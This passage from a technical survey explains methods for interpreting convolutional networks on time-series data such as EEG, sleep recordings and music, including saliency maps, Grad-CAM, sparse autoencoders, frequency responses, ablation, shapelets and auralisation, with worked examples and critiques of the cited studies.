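Wherever the peak filter responds, its saliency map is (1, 2, 1), whether the signal there is (1, 4, 1) or (0, 1, 0). The map shows how sensitive the filter is to each sample, not how much each sample contributed. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the contributions, which are (−1, 8, −1) for the first signal and (0, 2, 0) for the second.

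That product goes wrong when a bias is involved. With a bias of −5 and the input (0, 6, 0), the peak filter's activation is 7, but gradient times input credits the middle sample with 2 × 6 = 12. Integrated gradients, which Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, describe as a finer-grained version, average the gradient along a path from a baseline *b* to the input:

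importance of xₜ = (xₜ − bₜ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xₜ dα, with the gradient taken at b + α(x − b).

With a baseline of zeros, the middle sample rises from 0 to 6 along the path. The gradient is 0 until the sample reaches 2.5 and 2 after that, so its average is 2 × 3.5/6, or about 1.17. Multiplying this average by 6 gives 7, which matches the activation. The result depends on the baseline, and a flat line of zeros may be off-distribution for a network trained on EEG.

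A class activation map works with feature maps instead of samples. Wang, Yan and Oates (2016), in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, used it on a network whose last convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to a single number. If *A*ₖ(*i*) is the response of filter *k* at position *i* and *w*ₖ is its weight for a class, the class score is

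Σₖ wₖ Σᵢ Aₖ(i) = Σᵢ [ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i) ].

The expression in square brackets is the map. It splits the class score among positions in time, and stretching it to the length of the signal shows which parts of the signal contributed to the score.

An attribution map shows which positions in a signal contributed to a classification, but not which pattern the network detected at each one. Suppose the last layer has two filters. The filter for peaks has the feature map (0, 6, 0, 0) and a weight of 0.5, and the filter for steps has the feature map (0, 0, 0, 3) and a weight of 1. The class activation map is their weighted sum, (0, 3, 0, 3). It gives the second and fourth positions equal importance, but doesn't show that one had a peak and the other a step.

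On a benchmark with three simple shapes, Wang and colleagues could identify the features by looking at the signal under the highlighted parts of each class's map. These were a sharp drop for one class, a sharp rise followed by a gentle fall for another, and a long plateau for the last. In a recording of brain activity or engine vibration, however, the highlighted part may have no obvious shape, or it may differ from its surroundings only in frequency.

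As Rojat and colleagues point out, class activation maps need a network with global average pooling after its convolutional layers. Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, removes this restriction by calculating the weights from gradients. For a class score *y* and feature maps with *Z* positions each,

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i), map(i) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i)).

In the network above, the gradient at every position is the filter's weight for the class, so Grad-CAM gives the same map with any negative values removed. In other networks the gradient can vary over time, and averaging it loses that variation. If a filter's response raises the score early in a recording and lowers it equally later, its average gradient is zero and the filter contributes nothing to the map.

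### Two networks and two kinds of map on the same brain recordings

In *What does my network learn?* (2025), Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues studied how much an explanation depends on the network and the attribution method. They compared EEGNet, a small network designed for EEG that has three convolutional layers, with ResNet18, which was designed for photographs and has 18. One task was to identify which of three images a person was looking at, using 6,066 recordings from 26 people. The other was to distinguish recordings made before a sound from those made after it, using 16,000 recordings from 20 people.

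On the images, EEGNet was 52% accurate and ResNet18 53%, compared with 33% for guessing. On the sounds, EEGNet was 69% accurate and ResNet18 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then made saliency maps of the whole network and Grad-CAM maps of an early, an intermediate and a late layer. Their interpretability score measures how closely a map resembles the EEG itself. At each moment, it is the correlation between the map and the absolute size of the signal across the electrodes. The table gives the highest correlation over time, averaged over participants:

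| Map | EEGNet, images | ResNet18, images | EEGNet, sounds | ResNet18, sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM, early layer | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM, late layer | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues conclude that EEGNet's features are more similar to the data than ResNet18's, and that Grad-CAM gives more interpretable features than saliency. The table supports this for early layers, but with saliency maps ResNet18 scores slightly higher than EEGNet on both tasks. The choice of attribution method can therefore change which network looks more interpretable. On the sounds, ResNet18's early Grad-CAM maps weren't significantly better than its saliency maps.

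The zeros for EEGNet are probably there because its second layer merges the electrodes, so later maps contain timing but no differences between electrodes for the score to measure. The high scores for early layers are unsurprising, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because those layers are closest to the input. A first-layer feature map is a filtered copy of the EEG, and even a network with random weights might produce maps that resemble the EEG.

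Resemblance to the EEG is a questionable measure of a good explanation. Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't mean the network learned something irrelevant, since it may use patterns that disappear when recordings are averaged. Comparing the maps with each other is more informative. For both networks and both methods, the maps highlighted the first 0.3 seconds after an image appeared, when the brain's response is strongest. The maps differed in location, with EEGNet's highlighting electrodes at the back of the head, over the visual areas, and ResNet18's also including frontal or central ones.

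Saliency also produced similar maps for recordings made before and after the sound, though before the sound there was nothing to respond to. The Grad-CAM maps for the earlier recordings were weak and diffuse, as one would expect.

### Testing the maps against known answers

Nobody knows which parts of a real EEG a network should use. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) therefore simulated EEG and planted known features in it. In separate tests, the feature was a brief response at a particular time, a change at a particular frequency, or a particular pattern across the scalp. They added five levels of noise and compared twelve attribution methods.

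They also repeated the analysis on networks trained with shuffled labels and on networks with random weights. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both cases. Saliency maps often located the planted features well, but they barely changed in either case, so they didn't depend much on the class or on what the network had learned. In an earlier search, the same researchers had found that only 33 of 5,951 papers on deep learning and EEG explained their networks, and that saliency was the most common method among those 33.

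Grad-CAM changed as it should and was among the best at finding the right part of the scalp, but it was among the worst at finding the right time. Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues compared maps across electrodes at each moment, so their score depends mainly on location, which favours Grad-CAM, and hardly tests timing. The best all-round method in the simulation was DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a baseline input and passes the differences back to the input samples. But simulated features are simpler than real ones, and the ranking could differ for a network that combines timing, frequency and location.

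On real recordings, a map can instead be checked against the network's own output. In *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) set randomly chosen samples to zero and checked whether the drop in the network's score matched the total importance the map gave them. They applied seven methods to two networks and three EEG datasets. According to Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues, some methods did no better than random maps. Even when a method performed well overall, the quality of its maps varied between recordings, so a single striking map is weak evidence.

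Some maps do beat random ones. *Cortical-SSM* (2025) tested maps for the network of the same name, which recognises imagined movements from EEG. When the researchers restored or removed parts of a recording in order of their importance in the map, the network's confidence rose or fell faster than with a random order, on 100 samples from each of two datasets. For large networks pretrained on many EEG datasets, *EEG-Xplain* (2026) found that no attribution method was best across networks and that results were less consistent for time than for location.

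These tests all concern class outputs, but most of them would also work for a filter if its activation replaced the class score. Attributions for a single position in a feature map can also be checked exactly, because samples outside that position's receptive field must have zero importance. An attribution map that passes such tests can show which part of a long top-activating segment the filter used, and the segment shows what that part looks like.

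### Splitting filters into sparse features

Neither segments nor maps solve the problem of a filter that responds to several things. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers already use on image networks, try to separate them. With *x* for the activations of all filters at one moment, *h* for the features and *x̂* for the activations rebuilt from them,

h = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dh, loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|hⱼ|.

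Suppose the spindle filter and the slow-wave filter from the sleep network give activations of (1, 0) for a spindle and (1, 1) for a slow wave. An autoencoder with one feature per filter uses two features to represent the slow wave, with a penalty of 2λ. If it learns the direction (1, 1), scaled to length 1, as a separate feature, it uses only that one, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours one feature for spindles and another for slow waves, even though the spindle filter responds equally to both.

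The scaling matters because if the weights in *D* could grow tenfold while *h* shrank to a tenth, the reconstruction would stay the same but the penalty would also fall to a tenth. *TimeSAE* (2026), a method for explaining time-series models, guards against this and penalises the number of active features instead of their total size. The settings also affect which features are found. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies three audio encoders, which compress sound into lists of numbers, and tests feature lists 4 to 256 times as long as the input and values of λ from 0.005 to 0.15.

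Someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at its top-activating segments. *AR&D* (2026) automates this for language models that accept sound. Its autoencoder keeps only the *K* most active features at each step. The method then finds the audio clips that represent each feature most and least, and uses both sets to select features that seem to have one meaning. It generates captions for the most representative clips and summarises them to name the feature. But a caption describes the whole clip, so the name may refer to something that only accompanies the sound the feature detects. Accelerometer traces are also harder to caption than sounds.

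In these models, it can be hard to cut out the short segment that activated a feature. *AudioSAE* (2026) covers the speech models Whisper and HuBERT, which produce one list of activations for every 20 milliseconds of sound. Both models compare distant moments in a recording, so those 20 milliseconds may not contain what activated the feature. The features also depend on both the model and the data chosen to train the autoencoders. That data gave extra weight to music and environmental sounds, because speech would otherwise have dominated.

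*Dissecting Chronos* (2026) examined Chronos-T5, a forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of time series. Features in the early layers represented simple frequencies. Those in the middle of the encoder detected changes and mattered most for the forecasts. The final encoder layer had the richest set of concepts. This progression from simple to complex resembles the one in image networks.

*TSAE* (2026) argues that a standard sparse autoencoder ignores temporal order. Two overlapping stretches of a signal can look almost the same but activate different features, which makes top-activating segments hard to interpret. Its version encourages neighbouring stretches to keep the same features when their signals are similar, and limits the mixing of different variables. It also includes tests of whether changing a feature changes the forecast. *TSAE* describes the analysis of top-activating examples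 as well established for language models but underexplored for time series. Recent work on medical signals includes *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026), on a large pretrained EEG model, and *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), on clinical records.

Most of these models aren't convolutional networks, and a sparse feature isn't a filter. But when the autoencoder runs on a convolutional layer, the matrix *D* relates features to filters. Each column corresponds to a feature and each row to a filter, and each entry shows how strongly the feature involves the filter. In the sleep example, the row for the spindle filter would have nonzero entries for both the spindle and slow-wave features, and the top-activating segments of each feature would show the two patterns separately.

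## Explaining filters by frequency response and ablation

Engineers describe the filters in radios and hearing aids by their frequency response, a curve showing how strongly a filter passes each frequency. The same curve can describe a convolutional filter. For a filter in the first layer, it can be calculated directly from the weights, without any search or recordings. For deeper layers, an analyst can measure it with test signals. The curve doesn't show whether the network needs the filter. Researchers test that by ablation, which means removing all or part of the filter and checking how much worse the network performs.

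### From weights to a curve

At frequency *f*, a first-layer filter with weights *w*₀, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on multiplies the amplitude of a wave by the size of its Fourier transform,

H(f) = √[ (Σ wₖ cos(2πfk/fₛ))² + (Σ wₖ sin(2πfk/fₛ))² ],

where *f*ₛ is the sampling rate. Take the peak filter (−1, 2, −1) at 100 samples per second. At 25 Hz, each sample comes a quarter of a cycle after the one before, so the cosines are 1, 0 and −1 and the sines are 0, 1 and 0. The weighted sums are 0 and 2, which gives a gain of 2. The table adds other frequencies and, for comparison, a filter that smooths the signal:

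| Frequency | Gain of (−1, 2, −1) | Gain of (1, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Hz | 0 | 4 |
| 10 Hz | 0.38 | 3.62 |
| 25 Hz | 2 | 2 |
| 40 Hz | 3.62 | 0.38 |
| 50 Hz | 4 | 0 |

The peak filter's frequency response curve rises in an S shape from zero at 0 Hz to its maximum at 50 Hz, so the filter doesn't respond to a constant level and barely responds to slow drift. Activation maximisation with the mean squared response as its objective would return only a 50 Hz wave, which corresponds to the top of this curve. The curve also shows that a 40 Hz wave gets 90% of the maximum response and a 10 Hz wave about 10%.

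Short filters have broad frequency-response curves because a filter that lasts *T* seconds can only separate frequencies at least about 1/*T* hertz apart. A three-sample filter at 100 Hz therefore can't distinguish an alpha rhythm from a beta rhythm. The gain also leaves out timing, which is a reason to plot the weights next to the curve.

When the input has several channels, each filter has one frequency-response curve per channel. Anjum (2024), in *Parkinson's Disease Classification via EEG*, studied a network with a single convolutional layer of 59 filters, each with separate weights for 59 electrodes, which gives 3,481 curves. Instead of examining each curve, Anjum fed white noise into the trained network and took the spectrum of each filter's output. White noise has a flat spectrum, so the shape of the output spectrum comes from the filter.

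Most of the filters passed frequencies below 30 Hz, and many also passed a broad range around 60 Hz. In the training data, people with Parkinson's disease had stronger beta rhythms than healthy people, and the two groups also differed in a sharp artefact at 60 Hz. Anjum describes both ranges as clinically relevant, but the artefact is probably mains hum, which a network shouldn't rely on.

The curves also don't show that the network detects beta rhythms in particular. Each filter has 11 weights, which span 22 milliseconds at 500 samples per second. That is less than half a cycle of a 20 Hz wave, so the filter can't separate beta from neighbouring rhythms. The network classified 98.9% of the test data correctly, compared with 95.6% for the best of five deeper networks, but the test data came from only about nine people. Filtering out 60 Hz and testing again would show how much of that accuracy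 depends on the artefact.

### Sweeping a filter with sine waves

A deeper filter's weights don't apply to the signal itself, so the analyst can feed in sine waves of increasing frequency, one at a time, and record the filter's average activation for each. The average has to be taken after ReLU or over squared values, because the positive and negative parts of a linear filter's response to a sine wave cancel out.

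*End-to-End Environmental Sound Classification using a 1D Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) applied this to a first layer, with waves from 1 Hz to 8 kHz in steps of 100 Hz. The filters' frequencies followed a roughly logarithmic scale, as in standard models of hearing. However, the sweep has only five points below 500 Hz, where such filters are narrowest. The plotted layer also had 64 filters, to give a clearer picture, while the one in the classification experiments had 16, so the plot doesn't show the filters used in those experiments.

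The same procedure works at any depth. Sokolovsky and colleagues used short bursts of sine waves to find that a deep spindle filter also responded to slow waves. But in a nonlinear network, the curve depends on the amplitude of the test waves. If the peak filter has a bias of −5, for example, a wave of amplitude *A* activates it only when *A* times the gain exceeds 5. At an amplitude of 10, the filter responds to frequencies above about 11.5 Hz. At 2, it seems to respond only above 29 Hz, and at 1 it doesn't respond at all. The test waves should therefore have amplitudes typical of the recordings.

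A sweep also misses combinations of frequencies. Suppose a deeper unit adds the average activations of a slow-wave filter and a spindle filter, with a bias of −1.5. If a single sine wave can activate only one of the filters, raising its average to 1, the sum never reaches 1.5. The unit's curve is then flat at zero, and the unit appears to detect nothing. A recording with both patterns, however, gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Testing pairs of frequencies would reveal this, but 50 frequencies make 1,225 pairs, even at a single amplitude.

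Phase matters when several frequencies occur together. A sharp spike contains many frequencies whose crests coincide at one moment, while the same frequencies with random phases make noise. A unit may respond to the spike but not the noise. A frequency sweep tests neither, because it presents one frequency at a time.

Trained networks seem to have filters like these. *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks* examined 14 networks, one per person, that used EEG to identify whether the person was moving the left hand, the right hand or the feet, or resting. For each filter, the researchers fitted a sine wave and a straight line to the top-activating segments. The sine wave fitted best in the first two of the four layers they studied, but in the last it fitted only slightly better than the line, perhaps partly because any single wave fits a longer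 segment less well. Still, some filters in the last layer responded to a rhythm that grew stronger through the segment, and others to waves shaped more like the brain's mu rhythm than a pure sine wave.

### Changing the frequencies in real recordings

A pure sine wave is itself off-distribution for a network trained on EEG. Schirrmeister and colleagues (2017), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization*, started from real recordings and changed them slightly. They took the Fourier transform of each recording, added random noise to the amplitude at every frequency, kept the phases, and transformed the result back into a signal. They then measured how much each of the network's class scores changed between the original and altered recordings. After 400 rounds of different noise, they correlated the change in amplitude at each frequency with the change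 in score. Because the noise at each frequency is independent, a strong correlation at 10 Hz means that the 10 Hz amplitude itself affected the score.

The network was most sensitive to changes in the alpha, beta and gamma bands, which are known to carry information about movement. The score for resting rose with alpha and beta activity and fell with gamma activity.

Altered recordings can be off-distribution too, and small changes to an input can cause a network to make errors. *Perturbation Visualization*, a chapter of Schirrmeister's thesis, describes a check for this, in which accuracy on the altered recordings stayed above 99.5% of its original value. The noise therefore didn't disrupt classification, although a recording can look wrong to an expert even when the network classifies it the same way. Deleting a whole band is riskier. If the score drops when an EEG loses all its alpha activity,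 the network may rely on that rhythm, or it may be reacting to a signal that no brain produces. Swapping in the same band from another recording would at least keep the amplitude realistic.

The results describe the network, not the brain. When someone moves their right hand, alpha activity drops over the left side of the head. If both sides also share some background activity *n*, the left electrode might read *n* − 1 and the right one *n*. A good network subtracts the right from the left, which cancels *n* and leaves −1. Raising alpha on the right makes the difference more negative, which raises the score for "right hand". This does not mean that moving the right hand increases alpha on the right.

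The method also works on intermediate filters, with the filter's activation in place of the class score. *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks* applied it to four layers and multiplied each amplitude by a random factor close to 1, so that weak high frequencies changed by the same proportion as strong low ones. The researchers also shifted phases to test whether a wave's timing affected the filters.

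Early layers were sensitive to phase and later ones to amplitude. Phase sensitivity disappeared in the second layer for high gamma, in the third for beta and in the fourth for alpha. The researchers call this a specialisation of layers to the classical EEG bands, but pooling may explain much of it. In this network, each pooling step keeps the largest of three neighbouring responses. At 250 samples per second, one, two and three steps cover 12, 36 and 108 milliseconds, or about one cycle at 83, 28 and 9 Hz. Once pooling covers a full cycle, the largest response is much the same wherever the wave starts. Running the test on a network with random weights would show whether training adds anything to this pattern.

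### Removing parts of a sleep network

*A Systematic Approach for Explaining Time and Frequency Features* (Ellis, Miller and Calhoun, 2022) combines frequency responses with ablation. Its network classifies 30-second stretches of EEG from one electrode as waking, REM sleep, or one of three non-REM stages, from NREM1 (light sleep) to NREM3 (deep sleep). The first layer has 30 filters of 200 weights each. The EEG has 100 samples per second, so each filter spans two seconds, which is long enough to contain a whole spindle and to separate frequencies half a hertz apart.

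The researchers trained ten versions of the network on different splits of 78 people and analysed the best one. The average F1 score was 0.92 for waking, 0.79 for NREM2, 0.68 for NREM3 and 0.67 for REM, but only 0.39 for NREM1. They took the power spectrum of every filter and used a clustering algorithm to sort the filters into three groups:

| Filters | Main frequencies | Bands that mattered when removed | Comparison with sleep research |
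|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lower beta | Beta, above all for NREM2 | Sleep spindles (12–14 Hz) are typical of NREM2 |
| 16 | Upper beta, some theta and alpha | Beta, mainly for NREM1 | NREM1 isn't usually associated with beta |
| 11 | Delta and lower theta | Delta for every stage except waking, theta above all for REM | Delta waves define NREM3, and theta is common in REM |

They first set a whole group of filters to zero and measured the percentage change in F1. The delta and theta group mattered most for NREM2, NREM3 and REM. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave the same ranking for those stages, but the two methods disagreed on waking and NREM1.

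Group size complicates the ranking, because removing 16 filters is likely to do more damage than removing three. Ellis and colleagues adjusted the relevance scores by multiplying each group's share by the proportion of filters outside it. This only partly corrects for size, because if all 30 filters were equally relevant, the groups of 3, 16 and 11 would still score 0.09, 0.25 and 0.23. The ranking may therefore understate the importance of the three lower-beta filters.

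Next, they removed one frequency band at a time from each group by taking the Fourier transform of the weights, setting the band to zero and transforming the weights back. This leaves the recordings intact, but the inputs to later layers are then off-distribution, because they contain combinations of responses that never occurred in training.

No single band had much effect on waking, although the upper-beta group as a whole was important for it. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the network recognises waking by waveforms rather than by frequencies, but that doesn't follow, because filters and bands can substitute for one another. For example, *EEGNet* (2016), the original paper on the EEGNet network, describes a version with four filters in its first layer that detected whether a person had just seen a target image. Its score was 0.905, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the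 third filter lowered the score by 0.014 and removing the fourth by 0.031, but removing both lowered it by 0.085, almost twice the sum of the separate drops. Removing two or three bands at once from the sleep network would have tested whether waking depends on several interchangeable bands.

Finally, Ellis and colleagues looked for waveforms within the filters. They slid a window of 25 weights (a quarter of a second) along each filter, zeroed the weights inside it, and measured the change in F1 at every position. The largest effects came from short stretches of a few delta and theta filters. The first half second of one filter mattered for every stage. This stretch resembled a vertex sharp wave, a brief pointed wave typical of NREM1. Parts of four other filters resembled K-complexes, the large single waves that occur in NREM2, and had some effect on F1 for that stage.

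Removing windows from the three lower-beta filters had almost no effect on overall performance, as expected for filters that resemble steady sine waves. Such a filter keeps about seven-eighths of its gain at its main frequency after losing 25 of its 200 weights. Removing windows can therefore find a short waveform but tends to miss a long rhythm, while the test on frequency bands does the opposite.

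The results mostly agree with the clinical guidelines. The exception is NREM1, the stage the network recognised worst, which depended on beta activity even though the guidelines don't associate the two. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the network learned a false association. The matches with named waveforms are weaker evidence, because the researchers made them by eye after seeing the results. *TRIER* (2020) used an automatic detector on the first-layer filters of another sleep network and found proper spindles and K-complexes only in a version whose training had guided the filters towards such templates. The ordinary filters mixed several frequency bands.

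### Filters designed to be readable

Long filters like these make a first layer easier to interpret, but they make the network slow to train. Ellis and colleagues expect that filters of half a second or one second would be long enough. Their accuracy was lower than that of an earlier study with a similar network, which they attribute to their shorter recordings rather than to the filters.

EEGNet's first-layer filters last half a second. Each second-layer filter combines the electrodes for only one first-layer feature map, so an analyst can pair a frequency with a map of the head. In a version with quarter-second filters, the researchers read the frequencies by counting cycles. Three cycles in a quarter of a second mean about 12 Hz. A filter this short has a resolution of only about 4 Hz, so an analyst can't place it firmly in the alpha or the beta band.

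This restriction reduces accuracy very little. EEGNet has about 2,000 weights, compared with 150,000 to 176,000 in the deep network that Schirrmeister and colleagues designed. The two performed about equally well when tested on new people in four EEG tasks, though a method without a neural network beat both on one task. In Anjum's comparison, EEGNet scored 89.1% and the larger network 85.9%. But EEGNet's later layers mix the feature maps again, and their filters are as hard to interpret as any others.

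SincNet restricts the filters themselves. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, designed it to identify people by their voices. Every first-layer filter passes one band of frequencies, and training sets only the band's lower and upper limits, *f*₁ and *f*₂. The weights follow from the formula

g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n), with sinc(x) = sin(x)/x.

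The first term passes everything below *f*₂, and the second removes everything below *f*₁. A further factor tapers the ends of the filter. For a layer of 80 filters with 100 weights each, an ordinary network learns 8,000 numbers and SincNet learns 160.

On a dataset of 462 speakers, SincNet misidentified 0.85% of recordings, compared with 1.65% for the same network with ordinary filters. With 2,484 speakers, the rates were 0.96% and 1.00%. Some of the ordinary filters had noisy frequency responses or passed several separate bands. SincNet's filters concentrated on the pitch of the voice and on two frequency ranges that help to distinguish vowels.

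SincNet's filters cannot pass two separate bands or detect a particular waveform. They are also symmetrical in time, so none of them can distinguish a pattern from its reverse. These limits seem to do little harm in speech tasks, but they might matter more for a network that has to detect K-complexes or engine knocks.

A readable filter may also show where training started and not what the network learned. Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, tested filters with an adjustable centre frequency and bandwidth on two tasks, detecting speech and identifying birds. They started the filters from four different arrangements: two based on human hearing, one with even spacing and one random. If training found the best filters for a task, all four should have ended up alike. Instead, most stayed close to where they began:

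| Starting arrangement | Speech, fixed filters (F1) | Speech, trained filters (F1) | Birds, fixed filters | Birds, trained filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 0.841 | 0.862 | 71.6% | 73.4% |
| Mel scale (hearing) | 0.826 | 0.858 | 71.4% | 71.8% |
| Bark scale (hearing) | 0.834 | 0.860 | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Random | 0.802 | 0.807 | 68.1% | 71.5% |

*What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?* (2024) also found no appreciable change in such filters on three tasks, and suggested that the starting values may already be optimal. The table is evidence against that explanation, because the randomly initialised filters for speech barely improved even though better ones existed. SincNet's filters were initialised on the mel scale, which already puts more of them at low frequencies. Anyone interpreting such filters should plot them before and after training, preferably from more than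 one initialisation.

### Shapelets

A shapelet is a short waveform that a classifier compares with every stretch of the signal. Early methods cut shapelets out of the training data, and later ones learn them by gradient descent. *Random Dilated Shapelet Transform* (2021) explains that the comparison uses the straight-line distance between the shapelet and each stretch. The classifier usually keeps the smallest distance, which measures how closely the shapelet matches the most similar stretch of the signal.

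A shapelet *s* and a convolutional filter with the same weights are closely related. For a stretch of signal *x*,

‖x − s‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖s‖² − 2(x · s),

and *x* · *s* is the filter's ordinary response. *Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2016) therefore treats learned shapelets as a special case of convolutional filters, restricted to a common size. The term ‖*x*‖² makes an important difference, because it penalises large inputs. The poorly matched step (0, 30, 30) from earlier is at a distance of 39 from the shapelet (1, 4, 1). The stretch (1, 4, 1) is at a distance of 0. A shapelet's preferred input is the shapelet itself, at its own amplitude, so there is nothing to search for and nothing can grow without limit.

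One variant rescales the shapelet and each stretch of the signal to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the shapelet matches the same shape at any amplitude. This works better for sounds than for movements, because the amplitude of a movement is informative.

Restricting a classifier to recognisable waveforms also changes which problems it does well on. *Bake off redux* (2023), a large comparison of time series classifiers, found that the results of ROCKET, a convolution-based method, were negatively correlated with those of shapelet methods.

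A classifier may also need so many shapelets that they no longer explain much. Lee, Lee and Lee (2026), in *INSHAPE*, tested this on 128 public datasets. They compared the accuracy of three earlier methods with all their shapelets and with only the most important one, and measured how much of a signal the full set covers:

| Method | Accuracy, all shapelets | Accuracy, top shapelet only | Part of the signal covered by all shapelets |
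|---|---|---|---|
| LTS | 62.6% | 41.6% | 98.5% |
| ShapeNet | 72.1% | 32.5% | 89.4% |
| SBM | 73.8% | 40.2% | 98.1% |

A plot of the top shapelet would therefore leave out most of what these classifiers use. INSHAPE instead cuts each signal into segments, selects an average of 2.4 of them, and sets the rest to zero before classifying. It reached 84.1%, the highest of the seven methods compared. The selected segments still cover about half of each signal, and InceptionTime, an ordinary deep convolutional network, classifies them. An analyst can see which segments the network received, but not what its filters detect in them.

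*SEA-Net* (Rehman and Mondal, 2026) also builds the explanation into the prediction. The network scores every time step for every class and adds up the highest scores. On 85 of the public datasets it averaged 81.0%, against 82.7% for MILLET, a network of the same type with ten times as many weights. The scores show when the evidence for a class occurred but, like a class activation map, don't show which pattern the filters found there.

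## Explaining filters through spectrograms and sound

An analyst can show a signal's frequencies in a spectrogram or play the signal as sound, instead of plotting its waveform. Researchers have tried both on networks that process music and speech, since people may recognise a sound even if they can't interpret its waveform.

### How a spectrogram differs from a photograph

A spectrogram shows how much energy a signal has at each frequency and moment. To make one, a computer cuts the signal into short overlapping frames, computes the spectrum of each frame, and places the spectra side by side. Time runs from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. A drum hit appears as a vertical line, because it is brief and contains many frequencies. A held note appears as a stack of horizontal lines, one for its pitch and the others for its overtones.

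A convolutional network can process this grid with small square filters, as if it were a photograph. But a cat that moves up a photograph is still the same cat, whereas a sound that moves up a spectrogram gets a higher pitch. It may also change character. A note with components at 200, 400 and 600 Hz, moved up by 100 Hz, has components at 300, 500 and 700 Hz. These aren't multiples of the lowest one, so the result sounds less like a single note. (On a logarithmic frequency axis, the move multiplies every frequency by the same number and the note survives.)

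Sounds also add together, so one cell of a spectrogram can contain energy from a voice, a guitar and a drum at once. In a photograph, an object hides whatever is behind it, so most pixels belong to one thing.

A spectrogram can show that a preferred signal lacks realistic timing, as it did for Kostas and colleagues, but it can't add information that the search left out. For example, if a filter's preferred input is a plain 25 Hz wave, its spectrogram is a single horizontal line.

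### Why a preferred spectrogram may have no sound

Many audio networks take a spectrogram as input, so activation maximisation returns a spectrogram too. Turning it into a waveform that people can hear is difficult because the spectrogram contains the strength of each frequency but not its phase.

Different frames can have the same spectrogram, because a spectrogram keeps only the sizes of the entries in each frame's spectrum. For a frame of two samples (a, b), those entries are a + b and a − b. The frames (1, 2), (2, 1), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) therefore all give 3 and 1.

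The overlap between frames removes most of this ambiguity. Suppose the next frame starts one sample later and has the values 2 and 2. Its first sample must then be 2, −2 or 0. That sample is also the second sample of the first frame, which must be 1, 2, −1 or −2, so it can only be 2 or −2. The signal is therefore (1, 2, 0) or (−1, −2, 0), and the two sound the same.

The overlap also rules out many spectrograms altogether. If the first frame has the values 2 and 0, both of its samples are 1 or both are −1. If the second has 6 and 0, both of its samples are 3 or both are −3. The frames share a sample, which can't have a size of 1 and 3 at once, so no sound has this spectrogram. A search that adjusts every cell separately can easily return one like it. *DiffPhase* (2022) gives the general condition. With S for the spectrogram including its phases, STFT for the operation that turns a waveform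 into a spectrogram, and iSTFT for the reverse, S belongs to a real signal only if

S = STFT(iSTFT(S)).

The usual way to estimate the phases is the Griffin-Lim algorithm (1984). It starts with random phases, combines them with the known strengths, and converts the result into a waveform. It then computes that waveform's spectrogram, keeps the new phases, puts the original strengths back, and repeats. According to *Phase reconstruction from amplitude spectrograms based on von-Mises-distribution deep neural network* (2018), the algorithm adds artefacts to speech, such as extra reverberation. *GLA-Grad++* (2025) combines the algorithm with a diffusion model for speech. The result may sound better, but the combined method could add details of its own.

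If the preferred spectrogram has no matching sound, the algorithm can only return a sound whose spectrogram is close to it, and the unit may respond much less to that sound. An analyst can check by running the sound through the network and comparing the unit's activation with its activation for the preferred spectrogram.

### Listening to a genre classifier

Choi, Fazekas and Sandler (2016), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification*, avoided the phase problem by starting from real music. They trained a network with five convolutional layers of 64 filters to classify four-second clips as ballad, dance or hip-hop, and it reached 75% accuracy. They then traced each filter's response to a clip back to the input, with much the same reverse convolution that Truong and colleagues later used on EEG. To turn the resulting spectrogram into sound, they combined it with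 the phases of the original clip. *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (2012) describes this shortcut as common in software that separates the instruments in a recording.

Choi and colleagues called the method auralisation, and applied it to four pieces of music:

| Layer | Area that one response covers | What the researchers heard or saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 ms × 86 Hz | The starts of notes and drum hits |
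| 2 | 162 ms × 151 Hz | Bass notes, and notes without their starts |
| 3 | 302 ms × 280 Hz | A kick drum, and the starts of sung and piano notes |
| 4 | 580 ms × 538 Hz | Patterns that were harder to name |
| 5 | 1,137 ms × 1,270 Hz | "Textures", such as drums and harmony together |

The progression resembles the one in image networks, except that the deepest filters became less recognisable instead of more. Listening helped the researchers identify patterns, but not in the last two layers.

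Auralisation is a form of attribution, and its sounds make a filter's role seem clearer than the evidence justifies. The clip supplies the phases and the sound material, so a filter that responds to any part of a kick drum is likely to sound like a kick drum. One filter in the last layer stayed silent on the only hip-hop track of the four, and Choi and colleagues suggest it may help to identify hip-hop. But with only one hip-hop track, the filter could be reacting to anything that track lacks.

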